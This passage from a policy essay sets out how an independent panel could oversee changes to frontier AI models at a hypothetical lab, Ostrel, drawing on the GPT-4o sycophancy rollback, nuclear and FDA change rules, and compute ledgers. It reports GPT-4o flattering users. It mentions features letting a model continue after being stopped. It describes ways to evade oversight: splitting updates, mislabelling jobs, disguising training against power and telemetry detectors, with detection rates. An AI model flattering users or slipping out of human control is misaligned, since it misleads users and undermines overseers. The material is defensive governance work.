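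OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update" and did not announce it in advance. The company put the update through its ordinary checks, which included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI ran its tests for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, only on models that might be at the frontier.

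The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the model because the automated evaluations generally looked good and trial users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

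OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The mistake lasted only a few days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards OpenAI concluded, among other things, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence came from testers' impressions. It added tests for flattery, considered an optional early trial for interested users, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

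This one case can't show how often such warnings are right, because companies seldom publish the cases in which testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong. But sending a doubtful update to a keyholder might delay it by a week or two, while ignoring the doubt exposed a large part of ChatGPT's users to a model that encouraged bad decisions. The keyholder would also need the testers' comments, because a panel that saw only the scores would probably have approved the GPT-4o update too.

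### "Material" and "substantially modified"

Current AI rules largely let developers decide which changes matter. Under Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice, a company must update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains access to more tools. Kwon and Casper point out that the duty to reassess depends on whether the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. A company with poor tests may honestly have no such grounds, and a company that wants to avoid a reassessment can skip the tests that would supply them.

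The two US state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, also let developers set the criteria. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when it has "substantially modified" a model and must make new disclosures. Publication has some value, because critics can compare companies' criteria, and a company must publish material revisions to the framework within 30 days. It also makes sense to involve developers, because they know their models best and a fixed threshold in the law could soon be out of date.

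Kwon and Casper describe how the criteria can fail even if a company follows them. In their example, a company assesses an internal model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects new tools every day through February. By March the model may be much more capable. But if the company treats each change as immaterial, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary, which can omit the underlying test data.

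Under these laws, lenient criteria lead to late or missing disclosures. Under an approval rule, the same discretion would let a lab decide whether it needed permission.

### Ten changes that each pass

Suppose Ostrel-4.1 consists of ten changes to Ostrel-4, such as a longer memory, better error-checking and a faster way to search code. Ostrel counts a change as material if it adds more than 25% to the length of task that the model completes half the time.

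If the model makes mistakes it can't recover from at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it works for *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*), which equals one half when *t* = ln 2 / λ. If each change cuts λ by 10%, it multiplies the task length at which the model succeeds half the time by 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%. All ten changes pass Ostrel's criterion, but together they multiply that length by 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9. If the panel approved a model that could complete two-hour tasks half the time, customers now have one that can complete tasks of almost six hours at the same rate.

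Comparing each version with the last approved one, as Ostrel's rule already does for fine-tunes, would help, because the third change would take the total gain to 37%. But this comparison could still miss the combined gain if each of Ostrel's ten teams tested its own change on a fresh copy of Ostrel-4, without the other nine. Each team would then accurately report a gain of 11%. Ostrel therefore has to test the whole product, with everything that has changed since the panel's approval.

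Some combinations of changes are dangerous even if they don't affect any score. One change might let the model keep notes between sessions, and another might let it schedule its own future sessions. Each seems harmless alone, but together they could let the model continue a task after a person had stopped it.

### How a nuclear plant decides whether to ask

Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant on the basis of a detailed safety report, but it can't approve every replacement valve. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows the operator to make a change without prior approval if the change doesn't alter the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) and meets none of eight criteria. In plain language, the operator has to ask these questions:

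- Would the change more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident that the safety report already analyses?
- Would it more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety?
- Could it create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result?
- Would it exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
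- Would it depart from a method of calculation that the safety report relied on?

If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment before making the change. If every answer is no, the operator must record its reasons, keep the record for the life of the licence and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. NRC inspectors then check a sample of the evaluations.

In 1999 the NRC revised its rule to allow minimal increases in risk without approval. On a strict reading, the older rule required approval for any increase, however small. Under industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current figure and the regulatory limit. The current figure already includes earlier changes, so ten changes in a row could use up 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the original gap. To limit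 the total increase, the guidance also sets a separate ceiling that the dose may not pass, however small the latest increase.

### San Onofre's steam generators

The best-known dispute over the rule concerns San Onofre, a nuclear plant on the California coast that Southern California Edison operated. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes that keep it contained as it boils the water around them. In 2010 and early 2011, Edison replaced the steam generators in the plant's two working reactors with new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, used a different alloy and left out a central support column. Edison asked the NRC to approve related changes to the plant's technical specifications but concluded under 10 CFR 50.59 that the new design itself needed no license amendment.

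On 31 January 2012, less than a year after Edison had finished the second replacement, a tube in one reactor leaked and operators shut the reactor down. Very little radioactivity escaped. But inspectors found that tubes had vibrated and worn against each other, and eight tubes then failed pressure tests. Edison never restarted either reactor, and in June 2013 it announced that it would close the plant for good.

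In a July 2012 report, an NRC inspection team traced the wear largely to Mitsubishi's computer modelling, which had badly underestimated the speed of the steam flowing past the tubes. The team also concluded that Edison had given the agency all the information the rules required and had reviewed the main design changes in line with 10 CFR 50.59, but it left open whether Edison had needed approval for two changes in calculation methods. The agency later cited Edison for failing to verify the design properly. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported that the agency had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation.

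According to the inspection team, Edison had largely followed the procedure and still installed a defective design. The NRC might not have caught the error even if Edison had applied for an amendment, since its reviewers might have relied on the same calculations. A lab could likewise answer "no" honestly on the form and be wrong because its test was flawed, so the keyholder has to repeat some of the tests itself.

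Documents that became public in 2013 suggest that an approval rule can also discourage a safety improvement if the improvement would turn a minor change into a major one. According to Mitsubishi's analysis of the failure, its designers considered changes that would have reduced the steam around the tubes. They rejected these for several reasons, including that the changes might make the design harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. In a 2004 letter, an Edison executive had told Mitsubishi that the new generators would not be like-for-like replacements, although Edison later told the public they were. Edison said it would never have installed generators it believed to be unsafe.

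### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that its makers may want to retrain regularly. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan alongside the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission each time. This resembles the panel's pre-approved recipes for fine-tuning, but the FDA has worked out its approach in more detail.

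Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a plan for AI software has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing the software, and updating devices already in use, including the test results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes could affect one another, and their cumulative effect. If the manufacturer departs from the plan in a way that would normally need a submission, it has to apply again.

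The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI software used the example of a program that watches intensive-care patients' heart and blood-pressure signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detected as many real emergencies. If the retrained program could also predict an emergency before it began, the plan would not cover advertising this ability, because doctors would be using the program for something new.

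When another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to one with an approved plan, the law also requires the FDA to compare the new product with the version the agency cleared before any changes under that plan. Manufacturers therefore can't use a series of planned changes to move the standard for the next product.

These plans work best where success is easy to measure. Intensive-care software has one job, and the manufacturer can count its missed emergencies and false alarms. A general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and no single measurement would have been enough to detect the flattery in GPT-4o. A lab could reasonably get advance approval for monthly updates to a customer-support model, but it should not get it for "general improvements" to its flagship model, because the panel couldn't tell in advance which changes that phrase covered.

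### A classification procedure for Ostrel

Ostrel's draft clause already sets out which derivatives and settings need consent. It doesn't say who applies those tests, what evidence they need, or what happens if they are unsure. Five more paragraphs would cover this:

17. Before a change to a covered model or its configuration takes effect, a classifier must answer the questions in the table below in writing, with reasons. The classifier is an Ostrel employee whom the panel has accepted and who did not work on the change. Ostrel's leaders may not alter the answers.
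18. If any answer is yes, the change is major and needs the panel's consent. If the classifier is unsure of an answer, it counts as yes.
19. Each answer compares the whole product, as it would be after the change, with the last version the panel approved directly. A change that the classifier finds minor never becomes the new point of comparison.
20. Ostrel must send every form to the panel on the same day. Each month the panel checks a random sample of the changes classed as minor, and each quarter it compares the running product with the last approved version. If an answer should have been yes, Ostrel must restore the approved version until the panel decides.
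21. Only the panel's written record can show that the panel has approved a change or has agreed that it needs no approval. All Ostrel staff may read this record.

| Question about the change | What the question is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Does it need consent under paragraph 11 or 14? | A major change under a new name |
| Does it take capability, refusals or the length of unsupervised work outside the limits the panel set? | Small gains that add up |
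| Could it cause a kind of failure that the panel did not consider? | Problems that the existing tests don't measure, such as flattery |
| Does it weaken a safeguard or make the model harder to monitor or stop? | Features that are harmless alone but dangerous together |
| Does it change a test or the way Ostrel calculates a result? | A new method that makes the product look safer |
| Has anyone who tested it raised a doubt that is still unresolved? | Staff overriding testers who can't yet prove their point |
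| Did anyone leave out a safety improvement to avoid a yes? | The rule making the product worse |

A change that follows an approved recipe would need only confirmation that Ostrel followed it, and the emergency path would keep its own rules. For ordinary wording edits, the automatic tests could answer most of the questions within minutes. The question about new kinds of failure needs more thought and is the easiest to answer carelessly, so the person classifying the change should list the failures they considered. If the panel later sees the same failures on every form, it will have reason to suspect that people are not thinking about the question.

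Treating every doubt as a yes would give the panel a manageable number of extra requests, though Ostrel's engineers might complain that it would send the panel too many trivial ones. Using the same rough figures as before, Ostrel makes about 120 minor changes a month, of which 92 are prompt edits and 28 are derivatives. If classifiers were unsure about one in 20, the panel would receive six extra requests a month, on top of about a dozen others. The rule also gives Ostrel a reason to provide better evidence, because clear test results are the quickest way to remove a doubt.

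The bigger risk is that managers will press classifiers to sound more certain than they are. A classifier who wants to keep their job may find it easier to write "no" than to explain to the chief executive why a launch is late. Paragraph 17 gives the panel a say in who does the job, but Ostrel still pays the classifiers, so the panel has to check their answers.

### Ostrel-4.1 and the questions

Ostrel-4.1 would need consent on several grounds. The panel might have allowed the length of unsupervised work to rise by up to 25% when it approved Ostrel-4, but the classifier would find a rise of almost 190%, because paragraph 19 requires testing all ten changes together. The further post-training might have used new scoring instructions that rewarded the model for finishing long tasks, which would be a new training objective under paragraph 11. If the update included both the notes and the self-scheduled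 sessions, the classifier would have to report that the model had become harder to stop.

Ostrel could have avoided some of the delay honestly. The first two changes would have lengthened the model's tasks by only 23%. If the answers to the other questions were no, Ostrel could have released those two in January without consent, then sent the panel the full package, with its tests, before releasing the third. The panel might approve Ostrel-4.1 for customers whose staff review its work every two hours, and wait for more evidence before allowing longer runs.

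Ostrel's leaders couldn't avoid approval by releasing the ten changes one at a time over ten weeks, or by renaming Ostrel-4.1 "Ostrel-4, March edition", because the comparison with the approved version doesn't depend on the schedule or the name. It would work better for them to get Ostrel-4.1 approved, so that later changes are compared with it instead. With the same 25% allowance, a model that handles tasks of almost six hours could then reach more than seven before needing approval again. The panel should therefore set a fixed ceiling as well as a percentage, as the nuclear guidance does. For example, it might decide that no Ostrel model may work unsupervised for more than six hours without a fresh review, whatever the last approved version could do.

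### How many minor changes a small panel can check

Checking a prompt edit might take half a day, since someone has to read the form and rerun the tests. Checking a derivative might take two days, because someone also has to look at the training data. Suppose the panel has two full-time technical staff, with about 40 working days a month between them, and requests for consent take half of that time. In the remaining 20 days they could check seven of the 28 derivatives and nine of the 92 edits, which would take 18 and a half days. They could therefore check about one in four derivatives and one in ten edits each month.

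At those rates, a misclassified derivative has a 25% chance of being sampled. If Ostrel misclassified one derivative each quarter, the panel would have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of checking at least one of them within a year. That would be a deterrent if getting caught had serious consequences. The deterrent is much weaker for prompts, because a leader who needs only one bad edit would have a 90% chance of avoiding the sample.

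The quarterly comparison helps catch lasting changes, even ones the panel never sampled. It wouldn't catch an edit that Ostrel made a week before an election and removed the day after. For short-lived edits, the panel has to rely mainly on the automatic tests, which run on every change, and on choosing some checks by risk. It could set aside a third of its checks for periods such as elections, or for edits that touch politics, Ostrel or its competitors, and choose the rest at random. Ostrel shouldn't learn which changes the panel will check until it has filed the forms.

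A panel without staff could do far less. If its three members each gave two days a month, a dozen requests for consent at half a day each would use all six days and leave no time to check minor changes. If a lab funded three distinguished experts but no technical staff, the panel would have to accept the forms without checking them.

Even a well-staffed panel can sample only the forms it receives, so even a high sampling rate won't cover a change Ostrel makes or a derivative it trains without filing a form.

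## Checking that no model was left off the list

If Ostrel makes 360 derivatives in a year and registers 359, the panel could examine all 359, find nothing wrong and still know nothing about the unregistered one. To find an undeclared model, the panel needs evidence that doesn't depend on Ostrel's filings, such as the chips and electricity that training uses.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 that checking what a country declares can miss what it leaves out. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material it declared. Inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a weapon by several methods. Some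 of this work took place at undeclared sites, and some at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the model for an Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must also report fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of unreported enrichment.

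Inspectors can't find a model with a swab, because weights are files that someone can copy or erase in minutes. The closer parallel is between chips and centrifuges. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them. A lab can likewise use the same chips to train a model the panel has approved or one it doesn't know about. The panel therefore needs to know how many chips Ostrel has and how the lab has used them.

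### The model register

The model register is the lab's full list of its models and derivatives, with the parent of each. Under paragraph 10, an entry already includes the training objective, data sources and permitted users. To make omissions easier to find, it should also give the number of the job that produced the model, how much computation the job used, where Ostrel stores the weights and whether anyone still uses the model. Part of Ostrel's register might look like this.

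| Entry | Model | Parent | Computation added | Permitted users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Ostrel-4 | None | 10²⁶ | Public | In use |
| 431 | Ostrel-4R | 412 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 named researchers | In use |
| 432 | Variant of Ostrel-4R | 431 | 3 × 10²³ | None | Failed, weights deleted |
| 440 | Government version | 412 | 10²⁴ | 25 named analysts | Awaiting consent |

Entry 432 matters even though the model failed and no longer exists, because without it the panel couldn't tell the chip hours used to train that model from hours spent on a secret one.

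The register can't list every model. A long training run may save hundreds of intermediate versions, and researchers train thousands of tiny models from scratch. One entry per run is enough, unless someone uses an intermediate version for another purpose. A size limit can exempt the tiny models, but it shouldn't exempt derivatives of covered models, since a very small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour.

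Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs disclose how their internal models relate to their public ones, because this helps outsiders trace abilities and behaviour from one generation to the next. They also suggest disclosing the share of internal computing used to run internal models. A panel could use such figures to check whether a model is being used only as permitted. Suppose the 40 researchers' use of Ostrel-4R came to 5 million chip-hours in a quarter (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). That would be 125,000 chip-hours per researcher, equivalent to about 58 chips running day and night. The panel would reasonably ask whether automated agents were using the model too.

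### What regulators receive

Current law requires much less than this. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and to renew the statement every two years. The filing names the developer, so regulators will know which companies to question, but it does not list the developer's internal models. California's SB 53 has no such registration, so state officials have to work out which companies the law covers.

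Under both laws, regulators receive summaries of internal-use risks, normally every quarter. The summaries don't fill this gap because, as Kwon and Casper note, neither law provides an independent way to check them.

A summary proves how a company described its risks on a given date, so if a secret model came to light later, investigators could compare it with what the company had written. But a summary of risks is not a full list of models, so a developer could omit a model it considered harmless, or one it wanted to hide, and the regulator could not tell the difference from the summary.

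### From chip logs to a compute ledger

Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early design for using the chips themselves to find hidden training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, at random times so that the chip's owner couldn't swap in other weights beforehand. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

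Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explained each one. A fingerprint that matched no transcript would reveal a hidden run. If an owner had 100,000 chips and spread a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations over a year, the run would occupy about 4% of them. Shavit calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run within a month of its end. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 771 inspections, and one the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³, would take 24,300. For a fine-tune of 10²¹ operations, the same formula gives more than seven million inspections.

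Shavit didn't claim to cover fine-tuning. He also acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that the chips could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

A compute ledger needs less from the chips. It is an account that matches the lab's total chip-hours to the work it has declared. For Ostrel, the panel would build it in four steps:

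1. **Count the chips.** The panel gets a list of serial numbers from Ostrel, and separate figures from the companies that sold the chips. Its assessors then ask to see some chips chosen at random, which also confirms that Ostrel still has them.
2. **Log the hours.** Ostrel's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, already records which chips each job used and for how long. Because Ostrel controls the scheduler, the panel needs a second record to compare it with, such as readings from its own electricity meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building meters into chips to count clock cycles or other signs of activity.
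3. **Match the hours to declared work.** Every job has to correspond to a register entry, a listed experiment or an approved product.
4. **Sample the jobs.** Assessors check whether the chips were doing what the job's label says.

An honest quarter at Ostrel might produce this ledger.

| Declared work | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running approved models for customers | 95 |
| Training the next flagship model | 50 |
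| Post-training and derivatives | 25 |
| Research experiments | 20 |
| Idle chips, repairs and failed jobs | 17 |
| Unexplained | 9 |
| Total | 216 |

Some hours will always be unexplained, because jobs crash, logs have gaps and engineers forget to label their work.

### How large a hidden run would show

Ostrel's total is 100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours, or 216 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 35% of that. One chip-hour then delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 3,600, or about 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations. Dividing the number of operations in a run by this figure gives the chip-hours it needs.

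| Hidden work | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model | 10²⁶ | 79 million | 37% |
| Ostrel-4R | 2 × 10²⁵ | 16 million | 7.3% |
| A smaller run | 10²⁵ | 7.9 million | 3.7% |
| The government fine-tune | 10²⁴ | 790,000 | 0.37% |
| A narrow fine-tune | 10²¹ | 800 | 0.0004% |

If the ledger is accurate to within 5%, up to 10.8 million chip-hours could go missing without raising suspicion, enough for a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Leaving out the new frontier model or Ostrel-4R would be obvious, but any of the other three could be left out unnoticed.

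Leaders could hide a larger run by spreading it out over time. If they took 10.8 million chip-hours every quarter, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 22 months. The panel should therefore add up the unexplained hours over several quarters. If the ordinary gaps in Ostrel's records come to 2% or 3%, a gap that stays just under 5% every quarter needs an explanation.

The 5% is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one if the panel has little besides a power meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied how much hidden computation a perfectly accurate meter could fail to rule out. The energy an operation uses varies with the data and the number format, so very different amounts of work can produce the same electricity reading. In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, the theoretical worst case was hidden work equal to 1.16 times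 the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers also ran schedules that hid 41% of capacity in practice.

The limit fell to 34% under the assumption that inspectors could re-run the declared work on their own machines to see how much energy it should use. Inspectors would also need to know how fast the lab's chips were running, and there is no reliable way to check that yet. The limit was 5.9% with every further restriction in place, including the assumption that the hidden work resembled one particular kind of AI model.

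At full speed, Ostrel's chips could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter, so a hidden run of 10²⁶ would use 13% of their capacity. If Ostrel's chips behaved like the A100s, a meter could rule out the run under the 5.9% limit but not under the 34% limit. To get near 5% in practice, the panel must be able to trust the job records, so it needs to sample the jobs.

A power meter is more useful for checking simpler claims, such as whether chips are idle. In the same experiments an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a busy one can draw several hundred. If Ostrel reported thousands of chips as idle while they were drawing full power, the panel would know the report was wrong.

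### Telling training from other work

To hide a run of 10²⁶ operations, Ostrel would have to give the job a false label. "Running approved models for customers" would be convenient because that work uses so many chips. Several research groups have tried to detect this kind of mislabelling from the outside. Checking the precision of the numbers a job uses doesn't work well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that companies have trained large models at low precision, although people sometimes expect training to use more precise numbers than running a model does.

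Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with ordinary use of a model, and tested each disguise on a version of the program that had learned from the others but not that one. It caught at least 99.6% of the training spread over several chips. It did worst when the evader had studied its inner workings, catching between 43% and 87%, with the lowest rates on small fine-tunes.

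But the lab's own software reports these readings, so a dishonest lab could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari say their method depends on tamper-resistant counters and signed readings, and Kimpson and colleagues note the secure systems for this don't exist yet.

Inspectors can use their own sensor instead of relying on the lab's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, ordinary use of AI models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a detector trained on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, a small fine-tune mixed with ordinary use,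 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised this to at least 98%. The study used only one chip, and a lab with 100,000 chips would not want inspectors to clamp a probe to each one's cable.

One meter for a whole site would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in simulation. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Under the best disguise tested, it missed 13% of runs even after a full day of monitoring. In a small-scale test, though, that disguise made training need 93% more computation, so using it on a frontier run would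 nearly double the chip-hours and make the run easier to find in the ledger. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm.

Sampling with such a detector could close part of the gap in Ostrel's ledger. Suppose Ostrel hid a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which would take up about 8% of the 95 million chip-hours labelled as customer use. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 3% of other work as training. Assessors who checked 1,000 randomly chosen chips at random moments would expect about 31 flags if Ostrel had hidden nothing and about 110 if it had hidden the run. Even if a disguise cut the detection rate to 43%, they would expect about 64. The assessors would first have to measure the false-alarm rate on customer work they knew to be genuine, since Ostrel's rate might differ from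 the researchers'.

For a narrow fine-tune of 800 chip-hours, the chance that any of the 1,000 checks would land on it is less than 1%.

### Proving what a training run did

Detecting training is of limited use at a lab that is allowed to train. Kimpson and colleagues make this point about their own method, which can show that a run is under way but not whose run it is or how large. Ostrel's leaders could therefore pass off the training of a second model as training of the declared flagship, and the detectors would not reveal the difference.

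The panel would have to check that the flagship run did what Ostrel says it did. Shavit designed his transcripts for this, basing them on earlier work known as proof of learning. The lab saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used in between. The assessors can't afford to repeat the whole run, so they choose a stretch, start from the weights at its beginning, repeat the training and see whether they arrive at the weights at its end. An exact match is no more likely than when the panel repeats a fine-tune.

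Suppose Ostrel divided a run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 stretches and the assessors repeated 20 of them, chosen at random. Repeating them would take about 160,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the original run. If Ostrel had invented the records for one stretch in ten, the assessors would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of picking at least one false record.

Repeating the work also shows how long it should take. If Ostrel claimed that its chips achieved only 30% of their top speed when they achieved 35%, it could report 93 million chip-hours for a run that needed 79 million. It could use the difference to train a hidden model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Assessors who had timed a few stretches of the run themselves would notice the discrepancy.

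Other kinds of proof are at an earlier stage. In their study of power draw, Kimpson and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs of training depend on the lab's cooperation, and that a lab could easily pass some proofs that a model is answering requests by running a hollow substitute. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores whether measurements of timing and memory can show that a chip is busy even when inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. These measurements still have to be run on the lab's own hardware.

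Even a perfect proof would show only that the flagship's training, the run Ostrel declared, happened as recorded. The panel would still need the chip count and the ledger to know that no chips were left over for anything else.

### Finding small derivatives

The ledger won't reveal a narrow fine-tune or the use of the resulting model. If the fine-tuned model fits on one server with eight chips, running it day and night for a quarter takes about 17,000 chip-hours, or 0.008% of Ostrel's total. A chief executive could use a private version of the company's best model, with its refusals removed, without any visible change in the ledger.

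A full copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly a terabyte, so it's hard to overlook. But some fine-tuning methods save only a small set of changes to the original, and someone could keep that file on a laptop. To find these small derivatives, the panel has to look in records that different teams keep for their own purposes. The scheduler lists every job, the storage system lists every large file, and the access system lists who may use which model. Assessors can compare all three with the register.

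This comparison would find most accidental omissions and most secret projects by junior staff. A leader could tell all three teams to leave something out, but would need several people to keep quiet, any of whom could tell the panel. The derivative also has to run somewhere to be useful, so the panel can compare what is running on Ostrel's machines with the approved manifests. Neither check depends on how much computation the fine-tune took.

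### Chips outside the count

Ostrel could also train a model on rented chips or a partner's chips, or have an affiliate train it. A ledger that covered only Ostrel's own data centres would miss those chip-hours. Ostrel might also split the work into pieces that look unrelated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that different customers of a cloud company may be working for the same person. Rahman and Tajdari discuss developers who divide a run among several cloud companies to stay under a reporting threshold. Researchers they cite argue that this can be detected, but only if each cloud company can reliably tell what its own chips are doing.

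Shavit raises the same problem for owners who each contribute a few chips to a joint run. He proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from it. For runs of 10²⁵ operations and 10 million chips, he estimates this would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A government or an international body might manage that many inspections, but a three-person panel at one company could not.

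The panel can still require Ostrel to declare every chip it uses, whoever owns it, and to have its cloud providers and partners confirm the totals directly to the panel. An auditor could also check the company's accounts. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would cost almost $160 million, which an auditor would probably notice. A run of 10²⁵ would cost about $16 million. The narrow fine-tune would cost only $1,600, which could easily go unnoticed.

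A partner might also train a model at its own expense and send Ostrel the weights. No payment or chip-hours would appear in Ostrel's records, so the register has to include models that Ostrel obtains as well as those it makes. If the partner and Ostrel's leaders both kept the transfer secret, the panel would have little chance of finding it in the ledger. Shavit's plan for tracking chips from the factory would help by showing who owned enough chips to train such a model, but only governments could carry it out.

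### The trade-secret objection

Labs can reasonably object that a ledger would show when a new flagship run started, how large it was and how the lab divided its chips between research and customers. Charnock and colleagues accept that such details could reveal a lab's research strategy to competitors, including a new training run long before the model's release. They add that if the public learned that one lab had moved a lot of computing to internal research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same.

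They reply that the public can have general summaries, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements see the details. Labs already publish some of this information. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. Ostrel's panel already examines the company's models, prompts and data sources before approving them, so the ledger would add relatively little to what its members must keep secret.

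Technical measures can reduce the exposure further. In Shavit's design, inspectors would mostly see hashes, which are short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents. The design would also let a lab that didn't want visitors send the selected chips to a neutral site. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests running checks in a secure part of the chip, so that inspectors learn the result without seeing the model. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no code, data or weights.

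Physical sensors that can tell training from ordinary use might also pick up trade secrets. Kimpson and colleagues note that other researchers have worked out the design of AI models from the magnetic signals that chips give off. To reduce this risk, the panel could have its recordings analysed inside Ostrel's building, take away only the results and delete the recordings.

Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove the worry that regulators or other outsiders may dislike what they find. A lab can't expect an approval rule to protect it from that.

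### Ostrel's register and ledger

Five more paragraphs would add these checks to Ostrel's clause:

22. The register must include every model that Ostrel trains, modifies or obtains from someone else, including failed ones. Ostrel may leave out a model trained from scratch with less than 10²³ operations, unless it is a derivative under paragraph 8. Ostrel must number entries in sequence, add each within seven days, and never delete one.
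23. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, Ostrel must send the panel a ledger of all the chips that it and its affiliates own, rent or use through a partner. The ledger must give the chip-hours and register entry or declared purpose of every job. Suppliers, cloud companies and partners must confirm their figures to the panel directly.
24. The panel's assessors may check any chip or job without notice, install their own meters, and repeat any part of a training run.
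25. If unexplained chip-hours exceed 5% of the total in a quarter, or 3% over four quarters, Ostrel must account for them within 30 days.
26. Each quarter, the assessors must compare the register with Ostrel's job, storage and access records.

The 3% limit would leave room for about 3.3 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year, so a secret run of 10²⁶ would take about three years, and the resulting model might be out of date by then. These checks would also need more than the two technical staff assumed earlier, probably two or three more people or an outside firm.

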